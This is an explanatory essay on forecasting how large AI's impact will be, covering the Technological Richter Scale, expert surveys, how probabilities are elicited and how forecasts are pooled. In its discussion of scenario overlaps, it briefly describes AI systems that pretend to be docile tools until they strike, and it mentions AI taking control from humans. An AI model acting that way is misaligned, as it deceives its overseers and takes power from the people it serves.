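# Forecasting how large the impact of AI will be: eliciting, scoring and updating probabilities over discrete scenarios

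## What does it mean to forecast levels of AI impact?

Forecasting levels of AI impact means describing a few possibilities for how large the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be, and stating how probable each one is. One description might put AI on a par with credit cards, another with electricity, another with agriculture. Forecasters use this format because a date or a single number leaves out so much. Someone can predict the year in which an AI system will pass a given test without predicting whether this will change anyone's life, and no one statistic (economic growth, employment, electricity use) covers everything people mean when they ask how big AI will be.

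Two research groups collect such forecasts regularly. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel had 339 experts when its first results were published, and its members answer a new survey every month. Civil servants and computer scientists have written comparable lists of possible futures without assigning probabilities, some of them on principle.

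### Levels, distributions and resolution

Suppose a weather forecaster divides tomorrow's rainfall into three *outcome levels*: "none", "some, but less than 10 millimetres" and "10 millimetres or more". The levels must be mutually exclusive, so that no day fits two of them, and jointly exhaustive, so that every day fits one. Exactly one level will then turn out to be true. If the forecaster gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is a *distribution*, which has a probability for every level and a total of 100%. Honest probabilities can add up to more than 100% if levels overlap, or less if the list has a gap.

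Rainfall levels are also ordered from less to more, so we can add the probabilities from the highest level down to a given level. The sum is the *exceedance probability*, the chance that the outcome is at that level or higher. Here the chance of at least some rain is 50%.

The next evening, somebody reads the gauge and announces which level occurred. Deciding the outcome this way, by criteria the forecaster knew beforehand, is called *resolution*. Rain is easy to resolve, but there is no gauge for AI's impact on society, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

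Asking people for a whole distribution takes longer than asking for a best guess, but it shows how much weight they give to the alternatives. In a peer-reviewed paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that 59% of "net pessimists", the respondents who thought bad outcomes from advanced AI more likely than good ones, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A survey that allowed only one answer would have recorded these people only as pessimists.

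### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge*, the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which measures only the size of a technology's impact. Like the earthquake scale it is modelled on, the TRS is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact (tenfold, in the case of earthquakes), and large events are much rarer than small ones. The commentator Zvi quotes Silver's definitions of all ten levels in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for, and level 10 is a technology that defines a new epoch for the planet. Silver's example of a 10 is AI taking the dominant position on Earth away from humans.

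FRI adopted the upper part of the scale. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panelists state the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" will fall in each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040.

| Level | Description in the LEAP survey | Examples | Example distribution | This level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: commercially successful, important in its category | a leading brand of windshield wipers | 2% | 100% |
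| 6 | Technology of the year: disruptive in its field, with some ripple effects | the VCR | 8% | 98% |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurable impact on daily lives | credit cards, social media | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | Technology of the century: broadly disruptive in society | electricity, automobiles | 35% | 70% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 35% |
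| 10 | Epoch-defining event: alters the fate of the planet | the rise of humans | 11% | 11% |

The example distribution in the table is partly based on survey data, and later sections use the same six figures in their worked examples. The numbers for levels 8, 9 and 10 are the average forecasts of LEAP's experts in April and May 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They leave 30% for levels 5 to 7. FRI's summary does not divide that remainder, so the split into 2, 8 and 20% is illustrative. The split is at least reasonable, since the probability-weighted average of the level numbers is 8.04, close to the 8.06 that FRI gives for the experts who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026.

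Level 8, "technology of the century", is the most probable single level at 35%. The chance of a larger impact is also 35%, so level 8 alone doesn't summarize the forecast.

The boundaries between the scale's levels can be ambiguous. Silver uses decimals, rating Post-it notes 6.0 and the VCR 6.8 or 6.9, so everything from 6.0 up to 7.0 counts as a 6. The LEAP survey uses only whole numbers. Zvi thinks that AI, with the improvements already in sight, amounts to about 8.5. A panelist who agrees with him would have to assign that belief to level 8 by Silver's convention, but could easily round it up to 9.

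People can also disagree about where the examples belong on the scale. Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s, above the microwave oven. Zvi polled his readers on how the blockchain compared with several of Silver's 6s, and after a lopsided result he moved it down to "at best a low 6". Silver rates nuclear weapons a 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, even though their effect on daily life is often hard to see. He is judging expected impact, based on what could have happened. Panelists who apply the same reasoning to AI in 2040 would rate a dangerous but so far harmless system much higher than panelists who look only at what it has done.

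### Size, value, capability and adoption

The TRS measures the size of an impact regardless of whether it is welcome, so a level 10 could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened. Silver drew a separate chart of how outcomes divide between good and bad at each level. Zvi reads it as giving even odds at level 10, though he thinks the odds of a good outcome are worse than that. The word "net" in the LEAP survey is slightly confusing because a panelist could take it to mean that large harms and large benefits cancel out and leave a low level.

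AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which repeated almost all of its questions from 2016 and 2022, divided the future by value rather than size. It asked researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, exists at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five values for its long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Only the two extreme categories take size into account. An upheaval that enriched half of humanity and ruined the other half might count as "more or less neutral", but it would surely be a 9 on Silver's scale.

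The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, mix the two dimensions:

- In *AI-Fizzle*, progress runs out of steam and AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did.
- In *Futurama*, AI brings a revolution comparable to the industrial one, remains a tool, and does humanity a great deal of good.
- *AI-Dystopia* has the same technology as Futurama, with mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite.
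- In *Singularia*, AI systems improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilization, and treat humans as benevolent gods would.
- In *Paperclipalypse*, equally powerful systems oppose human existence or are indifferent to it, and humanity dies out.

Fizzle, Futurama and Singularia can be ranked by the size of AI's impact, from smallest to largest. The other two worlds differ from Futurama and Singularia only in how good or bad the outcome is. The five worlds therefore have no single order, so neither "Futurama or higher" nor an exceedance probability has any meaning.

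What AI systems can do is also distinct from what people do with them. Besides the TRS, LEAP has a second list, of three scenarios for the end of 2030. In *slow progress*, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In *moderate progress*, it is an effective collaborator to which people can hand projects of several days. In *rapid progress*, it matches or surpasses the best human minds and workers. Murphy and colleagues restrict these scenarios to capabilities, and count a capability as achieved once a system has it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional. The scenario would still be "rapid" if regulation or social norms kept a system with the rapid-progress capabilities entirely out of use.

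The TRS measures impact, which depends on adoption as well as capability. A panelist can therefore expect rapid progress by 2030 but only level 7 by 2040 without contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, three targets that forecasters tend to conflate. It attributes much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AI to this conflation.

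In AI Impacts' latest survey, conducted in December 2024, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. Sarma and colleagues, who discuss the same two questions in the 2023 survey, explain that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. The researchers who ran the survey, however, call the reason for such a wide gap unclear.

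*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, separates the dimensions more deliberately. It combines six "critical uncertainties" (capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation) into five scenarios on three technological trajectories. If progress slows, the result is either *Slow Burn*, with limited adoption and little disruption, or *Open Frontier*, with wide adoption and considerable job losses. If progress continues at its present pace, the result is either *Augmented Growth*, in which labour markets adapt, or *Transformation Economy*, in which AI replaces people in most tasks. *Take-Off*, the only scenario on the third trajectory, combines AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks with severe risks from systems that do not act as intended. AI is about equally capable in *Slow Burn* and *Open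 Frontier*, but its impact differs, which shows that capability and impact are only loosely related.

### Gaps and overlaps

None of these lists passes the rainfall test outright, and they fail it in different ways.

LEAP's version of the TRS has no level below 5, so the set is not strictly exhaustive, and the lowest level should read "5 or lower". The omission hardly matters for AI, because level 5 requires only a commercially successful product, and around 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

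The top of the scale is more troublesome. Zvi finds it hard to imagine a world that reaches level 9 and stays there, because AI that powerful would soon help to build something that deserves a 10. If he is right, the 24% on level 9 in the example distribution mostly covers worlds that are on their way to level 10 but haven't reached it by the end of 2040, so the deadline separates the two levels more than their definitions do.

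Murphy and colleagues close the gaps between LEAP's three scenarios by instruction. They concede that progress may be slow in some capabilities and fast in others, and tell panelists to pick whichever scenario fits best overall. With a best-fit rule any list becomes exhaustive, at the price of putting very different worlds under one heading. "Slow progress" must take in everything from complete stagnation to the rather able assistant of its description, which can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. This description is also ageing quickly. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, of 12 hours at a success rate of around 50% as of February 2026. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs and half is not "reliably", but the floor of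 the list may turn out to be close to where AI already stood in 2026. (Critics also disputed the wording of the question, and FRI changed how it reports the answers.)

AI Impacts' five values cover every possible judgment of a world with high-level machine intelligence, but omit futures in which such machines never appear.

Aaronson and Barak do not claim that their list of worlds is complete. They took the format from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to different answers to open problems in mathematics. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude each other, and we already live in one of them without knowing which. AI's effects also depend on human choices, so the future may mix several worlds or move from one to another. Aaronson and Barak add that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist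 John Preskill commented on their post to ask about a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one feels about being a cyborg.

The descriptions of Futurama and Paperclipalypse have a worse overlap. In one version of Paperclipalypse, the AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they strike. Until then, the world would look like Futurama, and whoever had to resolve the forecast would record it as Futurama.

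The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios "not mutually exclusive" and expects the real future to contain elements of each. The scenarios also leave out any policy response by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. A forecaster could at most estimate how likely each scenario would be if the government did not respond.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

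Aaronson and Barak aim only to make assumptions explicit, and assign no probabilities. The Government Office for Science also assigns none, and treats estimating each scenario's likelihood as outside the scope of its work. Its reasons are those of scenario planners generally, who distinguish risk, where the possible outcomes are known and their odds can be estimated, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. On this view, more data or calculation will not remove deep uncertainty, and planners do better to ask how a policy would hold up in several contrasting futures.

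Sarma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from defence planning. (Language models drafted their text, and human researchers directed and reviewed the work.) Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given decision would change that chance.

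The probabilities express beliefs rather than observed frequencies, because no one can count how often civilizations have invented AI. A figure such as 24% can therefore make a hunch look like a measurement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

The case for probabilities begins with comparison. Two people who both call rapid progress "plausible" may mean 5% and 60%, and neither will notice. Once they write the numbers down the disagreement is visible, and so is any later change of mind: FRI could report that its experts had moved towards higher levels within nine months only because it had their earlier distributions. Accountability comes next. Murphy and colleagues started LEAP because public debate about AI is full of bold claims that rarely end in a forecast precise enough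 to be wrong. (Their own TRS question is an awkward case, since they call it "inherently subjective" and do not plan to resolve it.)

The third argument for probabilities is that decisions can depend on them. Suppose a government can set up an emergency capacity that costs £1 billion and would prevent £15 billion of losses if AI reaches level 10, and nothing otherwise. Under the example distribution, the expected benefit is 11% of £15 billion, or £1.65 billion, so the project is worth its cost. For an adviser who gives level 10 only 3%, the expected benefit is £450 million, so the project is not worth its cost. The break-even probability is just under 7%. With a list of scenarios but no probabilities, the minister would know only that the money would help in one case out of six.

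Planners who decline to give numbers usually still judge likelihood. For the original version of the British scenarios, officials started from 32 combinations of extremes, removed the implausible ones, and had experts vote on the remaining 13. Calling a combination implausible is a coarse probability judgment. The 2026 edition states that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Aaronson and Barak write that the effect of regulation depends largely on "which scenarios we consider most likely", a question they leave open. Defence ministries also judge likelihood when they prepare for a war over Taiwan but not for an invasion from space.

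Climate researchers had this argument in the early 2000s. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to assign them probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous futures were, and would make up their own estimates if experts didn't provide them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on social choices, and that probability as natural scientists understand it doesn't apply to such choices. Schneider's worry proved at least partly justified. Many researchers used a very high emissions pathway, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although its developers had intended it as a high-end case. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather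 and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading and the pathway increasingly unlikely.

Much of the disagreement over AI scenarios seems to depend on whether the scenarios are narratives or outcome levels. Narratives are hard to assign probabilities to. The Government Office for Science scores each of its six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and the chance that the world will match any one of its five narratives in every detail is close to zero. "Take-Off: 20%" could therefore only mean that the future will resemble Take-Off, and readers would differ on how close the resemblance must be. Outcome levels deliberately include little about how the world reaches them, so a forecaster can make them mutually exclusive and exhaustive, or nearly so. Planners could use both. Without their narrative detail, the three British trajectories form an ordered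 scale of capability, and forecasters could assign probabilities to its levels once someone had defined the boundaries between them. The five narratives could still be used to test policies within each level.

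## How should forecasters be asked for their probabilities?

Few people already have a probability distribution over AI's impact. They work one out when asked, and the number of options, the order of the questions and the units of the answer can all change the result. *Elicitation* is the procedure for obtaining and recording these probabilities.

### Four ways of asking

The table shows the example distribution in four forms. The last column gives the probability of reaching each level or a higher one, given that the world has reached the level below.

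| Level | Direct allocation | Counters (20 in all) | This level or higher | Conditional step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0 | 100% | – |
| 6 | 8% | 2 | 98% | 98% |
| 7 | 20% | 4 | 90% | 92% |
| 8 | 35% | 7 | 70% | 78% |
| 9 | 24% | 5 | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 2 | 11% | 31% |

LEAP uses *direct allocation* for the TRS, in which panelists write a percentage beside each of the six levels and the percentages must total 100%. The form is quick to fill in, and the required total reveals when a panelist's separate guesses add up to too much, such as 130%. But a panelist who has written 2%, 8%, 20%, 35% and 24% for the other five levels has to give level 10 the remaining 11%, whether or not she has thought about how likely that level is.

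A forecaster can instead place counters in bins, one bin per level. With 20 counters, each is worth 5%. She can see the shape of her forecast as she builds it, and move a counter when a pile looks too high. But this rounds her probabilities to multiples of 5%. In the example, the 2% on level 5 becomes zero, and two counters on level 10 could stand for anything from about 8% to 12%.

With *exceedance questions*, forecasters give the probability of level 6 or higher, then level 7 or higher, and so on. Subtracting each answer from the one before it gives the probabilities of the individual levels. This form reveals contradictions that direct allocation hides. For example, someone might give 30% to "9 or higher" and 35% to level 10, even though "9 or higher" includes level 10. Subtraction also magnifies small errors, since answering 75% rather than 70% for "8 or higher" takes five percentage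 points from level 7 and adds them to level 8.

The fourth form is a chain of conditional steps. If AI's impact by 2040 is at level 8 or higher, how probable is level 9 or higher? The example implies 35 ÷ 70, or 50%. Given 9 or higher, the probability of 10 is 11 ÷ 35, or 31%. Multiplying 70% × 50% × 31% gives 11% again. A chain brings out beliefs about how the levels are related. A panelist who shares Zvi's doubt that a world could stay at level 9 should probably answer the last step with much more than 31%, unless she expects the deadline to arrive first. But errors compound. If both conditional answers are ten points too high, the probability of level 10 rises from 11% to 17%.

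For numerical quantities such as electricity use, Murphy and colleagues ask forecasters for a middle estimate and for the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Asking for these percentiles would work badly on a six-level scale, because the answers for the example distribution would be just "7, 8, 9", which omit the 11% probability on level 10.

### The pull of an equal split

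Somebody who knows nothing about next week's weather might reasonably give Sunday a one-in-seven chance of being the hottest day. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, the same person may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and give an answer closer to 50%. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested pairs of questions like this in 2003. When the wording brought all the possibilities to mind, 49% of people gave exactly the answer implied by an equal split among them (one in seven for Sunday), compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording.

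The effect persists even when people know something about the subject. In another of their experiments, people read an extract from a job applicant's letter of recommendation and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with yes-or-no wording and 23% with wording that brought all the candidates to mind. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the results, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect in one of the weather-type questions or in the experiment where people chose between options with real rewards.

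This distortion is called *partition dependence* because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that people start by splitting probability equally among the options they see, then adjust too little. Across five studies, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the bias persisted even when people could answer with a lower and an upper probability.

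Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a reported probability as a weighted mixture of the support a person sees for an event and an equal split. Suppose the weights are 70% and 30%:

reported probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (1 ÷ number of options)

A forecaster who believes level 10 has an 11% chance would then report 7.7 + 5.0 = 12.7% on a form with six options. If the form merged levels 5 to 7 into "7 or lower", leaving four options, she would report 7.7 + 7.5 = 15.2%.

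| Level | Belief | Reported with six options | Reported with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| 9 | 24% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 11% | 12.7% | 15.2% |

The 30% weight on an equal split is illustrative, and people who think about AI for a living may well be less susceptible to this bias. With that weight, a forecaster who believes "8 or higher" has a 70% chance would report 64% on LEAP's form, because three of its six options lie below level 8. On a form with all ten of Silver's levels, the same forecaster would report 58%.

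Exceedance questions have the same problem, because each one is a yes-or-no question with an equal split of 50%. With the same weights, our forecaster would answer 22.7% when asked about level 10 alone, twice what she believes. A chain of three steps starting at "8 or higher" would give 64% × 50% × 37%, or 11.8%, which is close to what she believes only because the errors happen to cancel. Starting the chain at "6 or higher" adds two steps and lowers the probability of level 10 to 8.5%.

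A survey can measure the pull towards the equal split by giving two random halves of its panel different forms. In the example, the reports differ by 2.5 points and the equal splits differ by 1/4 − 1/6, or 1/12, so the weight on the equal split must be 12 × 2.5%, or 30%. The surveyor can then recover the original 11% from the reported 12.7%. This needs a lot of people, though. If individual answers for level 10 have a standard deviation of 15 points, two groups of 170 (roughly the size of LEAP's expert panel, split in half) would give a difference with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true gap of 2.5 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

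Clemen and Ulu propose a different correction and report preliminary evidence that it works. The arithmetic of exceedance questions shows how a correction is possible. Our forecaster would answer 39.5% for "9 or higher" and 22.7% for level 10. Both answers contain the same 15 points of bias (30% of 50%), so subtracting one from the other removes the bias and leaves 16.8%, which is 70% of her true belief in level 9. The same holds for levels 6 to 8, so levels 6 to 9 keep their proportions to one another and all the distortion ends up in levels 5 and 10.

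### Unpacking

A longer list can also change people's answers by reminding them of things. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

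The support for a general description is usually less than the combined support for its parts, and never more. Splitting a description into parts, or *unpacking* it, therefore tends to raise its total support.

Asking for probabilities in more detail does not reliably make them more accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The average probability for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, listing specific causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. About 92% of deaths were natural, so the added detail made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

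When the probabilities have to total 100%, unpacking one level moves probability to it from the others. Forecasters would probably give level 10 more probability if the form described four separate routes to it (say, AI taking control, AI ending ageing, AI remaking the economy beyond recognition and AI settling space) than if it described the level in a single line. LEAP's descriptions include several examples for level 9 but only one for level 10. Nobody has measured whether this lowers the probability forecasters give to level 10.

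### Are people's distributions too narrow?

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they are usually right much less than 90% of the time. Psychologists call this *overprecision*. On the TRS, an overprecise forecaster would put nearly all of the probability on two adjacent levels without good reason.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of possible values into intervals and asked people for a probability on each one, with a total of 100%. They then computed the range that held 90% of the probability. These computed ranges contained the true value more often than ranges that people stated directly. In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, and the computed ranges contained the true temperature 88% of the time, compared with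 74% for the stated ranges. The figures were 74% and 29% when 116 online participants forecast Washington's weather, and 77% and 54% when 334 people estimated the years in which American presidents were first elected.

The remedy helped every time, but people came close to 90% only in the first experiment. The computed ranges were never better centred on the truth, so people seem to have become more cautious without knowing any more. In the Washington experiment, a finer grid also led to narrower ranges. People with about twenty intervals gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, against 4.2 for people with about ten, so they adjusted for the finer intervals, but not enough.

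Another possible explanation is that a person who sees nine boxes may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even in those she considers impossible. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants predicted, for instance, how many points a basketball team would score. Some then filled in a distribution, and all of them stated how likely their own prediction was to be within five points of the result. Hu and Simmons expected distributions to lower confidence, but in ten preregistered studies, filling one in usually raised it. In the last two studies, with 1,105 and 946 participants, it raised confidence by a little over five percentage points, even though participants were already overconfident.

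In those two studies, assigning probabilities to ranges raised people's confidence significantly, perhaps because they put most of the probability near their first guess and then took the result as confirmation. Ticking the ranges that might contain the answer did not raise confidence significantly. In the groups that did both tasks, more than 60% of participants gave some probability to ranges they had just left unticked.

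These results conflict less than they seem to. Hu and Simmons measured how sure people felt about a best guess, whereas a survey like LEAP publishes the distribution itself, and in the earlier experiments the distributions were wider and contained the truth more often. That is a good reason to ask about every level, although the unticked ranges suggest not reading much into small probabilities at the edges. The 2% on level 5 in the example could reflect a real belief or just reluctance to leave a box empty.

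### Units, wording and reference values in AI surveys

Very small probabilities are the hardest to elicit. In a survey of the public that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower.

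The units and the examples changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. People filling in a box for percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. A list of freak accidents suggests to people that the probability they are estimating is similarly small. Neither median is a very reliable measure of what the public believes. The problem is smaller for level 10, at 11%, but a panelist who thinks its probability is 1 in 5,000 can hardly express this on a form designed for whole percentages.

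Researchers are also susceptible to wording effects, which may explain part of the gap between their forecasts for automating every *task* and every *occupation*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the dates with a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, so Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the gap reflects deployment fits badly. Another possible explanation is that respondents gave a late date for all occupations more readily because they already had a hard-to-automate job in mind. Earlier questions had asked them to estimate dates for several particular jobs and to think of one that would be among the last to be automated.

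In the same survey, some researchers named the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90%, and others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead. Asking about fixed years produced later forecasts. LEAP's TRS question also fixes the date, so it may draw somewhat more cautious answers than a question about when AI will reach level 9.

Background information can act as an anchor. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, and the median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Nobody knows what the panelists would have forecast if they had been given the higher figure. Forecasters' earlier answers can also act as anchors. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and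 colleagues, 2016) adds two such anchors to the model that treats a stated probability as a mixture of the forecaster's belief and an equal split across the scenarios. It includes them because online surveys have no interviewer to notice when someone is repeating a previous number.

Finally, surveyors have to ask for the quantity they want to report. LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each of its scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, which is not the same as the probability of each scenario.

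### Do group methods help?

Organisations that consult experts often have them exchange views before settling on their numbers. There are three well-known protocols:

- In *Delphi*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds.
- *IDEA* stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss the differences and make second private estimates, which the organisers then combine.
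- In *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator takes private judgments and then leads the group to a single distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold.

Delphi has the longest record. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of first-round answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA by having 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The estimates made after discussion turned out better, partly because people had discovered that they understood the questions differently.

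SHELF is one of the few elicitation tools still in active development, but its benefits are hard to establish. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) write in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that the practical value of elicitation methods is extremely difficult and costly to evaluate, because a proper trial needs many high-level experts to do complex work with unfamiliar tools.

All this evidence comes from questions whose answers became known. Discussion can still help panelists forecast AI's impact by clearing up ambiguities. For example, two panelists who give level 9 different probabilities may find that one of them rounds 8.5 up to 9. Discussion is less likely to settle deeper disagreements. In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks, experts and superforecasters argued for months, with incentives to persuade one another, but their forecasts of the danger from AI barely converged.

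### A procedure for a six-level question

The experiments support the following procedure for the TRS question. Each step draws on a tested method or guards against a measured bias, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on forecasts about AI.

1. Fix the definitions, the deadline and the treatment of in-between cases such as 8.5. Relabel the lowest level "5 or lower", and give every level the same number of examples. Try the form on a few people and have them explain each level in their own words.
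2. Before asking for numbers, have forecasters write down the best reasons for expecting a higher level than their first guess, and a lower one. In a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Haran and colleagues describe, people became less overconfident after considering evidence against their own answers.
3. Let forecasters tick the levels that they consider possible. This probably won't change their confidence, but it makes padding visible later.
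4. Ask for a percentage on every level, with a total of 100%. Don't show anyone else's forecast yet.
5. Calculate the exceedance probabilities and the last two conditional steps from these answers, display them and invite corrections. Calculating them avoids the pull towards 50% that separate yes-or-no questions would create.
6. If any level has less than 1%, ask for it again as "1 in X", with reference events that range from common to very rare.
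7. Give a random part of the panel a form with levels 5 to 7 merged, and publish the difference.
8. Share the anonymous forecasts and reasons, allow discussion, and collect a second private forecast. Keep both.

Suppose a panelist ticks levels 6 to 10 and then enters 5, 10, 25, 30, 20 and 10% for levels 5 to 10. The form flags the 5% because she left level 5 unticked. She decides that she can't quite exclude that level, so she leaves 1% there and moves the other four points to level 7. Her figures also imply a 33% chance of level 10 if AI reaches level 9 or higher. She thinks this is too low, because she expects a world with such powerful AI to move past level 9 quickly. She keeps 30% for the two levels together but splits it into 13% for level 9 and 17% for level 10. Her final forecast is 1, 10, 29, 30, 13 and 17%. Her probability for level 10, the most extreme outcome, has risen by seven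 points, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

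## How are many people's distributions combined, and what do they say?

LEAP receives several hundred distributions for its TRS question, but a newspaper or a minister wants a single one. FRI could combine them in several ways, and the choice between two reasonable methods can change which level comes out as the most likely.

### Medians that don't total 100%

For most of its questions, FRI reports the median, which has as many answers above it as below, so a few extreme answers can't move it far. But when panelists divide their probability among several levels, the medians for those levels may not total 100%. If three panelists give three levels (80%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 80%, 10%) and (10%, 10%, 80%), the median for each level is 10%, so the medians total 30%. If they give (50%, 50%, 0%), (50%, 0%, 50%) and (0%, 50%, 50%), each median is 50%, so the medians total 150%.

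Real surveys have the same problem. When AI researchers judged the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence in 2016, their median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "good", 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The remaining 40% isn't necessarily the median probability they gave a neutral outcome, because the medians for separate outcomes need not add up to 100%.

Murphy and colleagues say they report averages on LEAP's two questions with categories (the TRS and the progress scenarios) because averages always total 100% if every individual forecast does.

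A surveyor who worries about extreme answers could instead take the median of each exceedance probability. These medians never increase from one level to the next higher one, so subtracting them gives a proper distribution. For the first three panelists above, the medians are 90% for the middle level or higher and 10% for the highest level, which gives (10, 80, 10). This matches one panelist's forecast exactly and doesn't show that the other two disagreed.

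### Two kinds of average

The two most studied ways of combining distributions are the *linear pool* and the *logarithmic pool*, according to Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. The linear pool is a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, level by level:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the first person's probability for the level and w₁ is the weight on that person. The weights total 1, and LEAP's averages weight everyone equally. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, with the weights as powers:

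pooled probability = c × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

The constant c rescales the results so that they total 100%.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast three levels and their opinions count equally.

| | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Linear pool | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Logarithmic pool | 31% | 38% | 31% |

For the logarithmic pool, the lowest and highest levels each get √(0.60 × 0.10), or 0.245, and the middle level gets √(0.30 × 0.30), or 0.3. The three numbers add up to 0.79, and dividing each by 0.79 gives the last row. The middle level is the least likely in the linear pool and the most likely in the logarithmic one.

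The linear pool suits someone who thinks either Anna or Ben is right but can't tell which. Neyman and Roughgarden interpret the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. Anna has strong evidence against the highest level and Ben has strong evidence against the lowest, so averaging their evidence leaves the middle level most probable.

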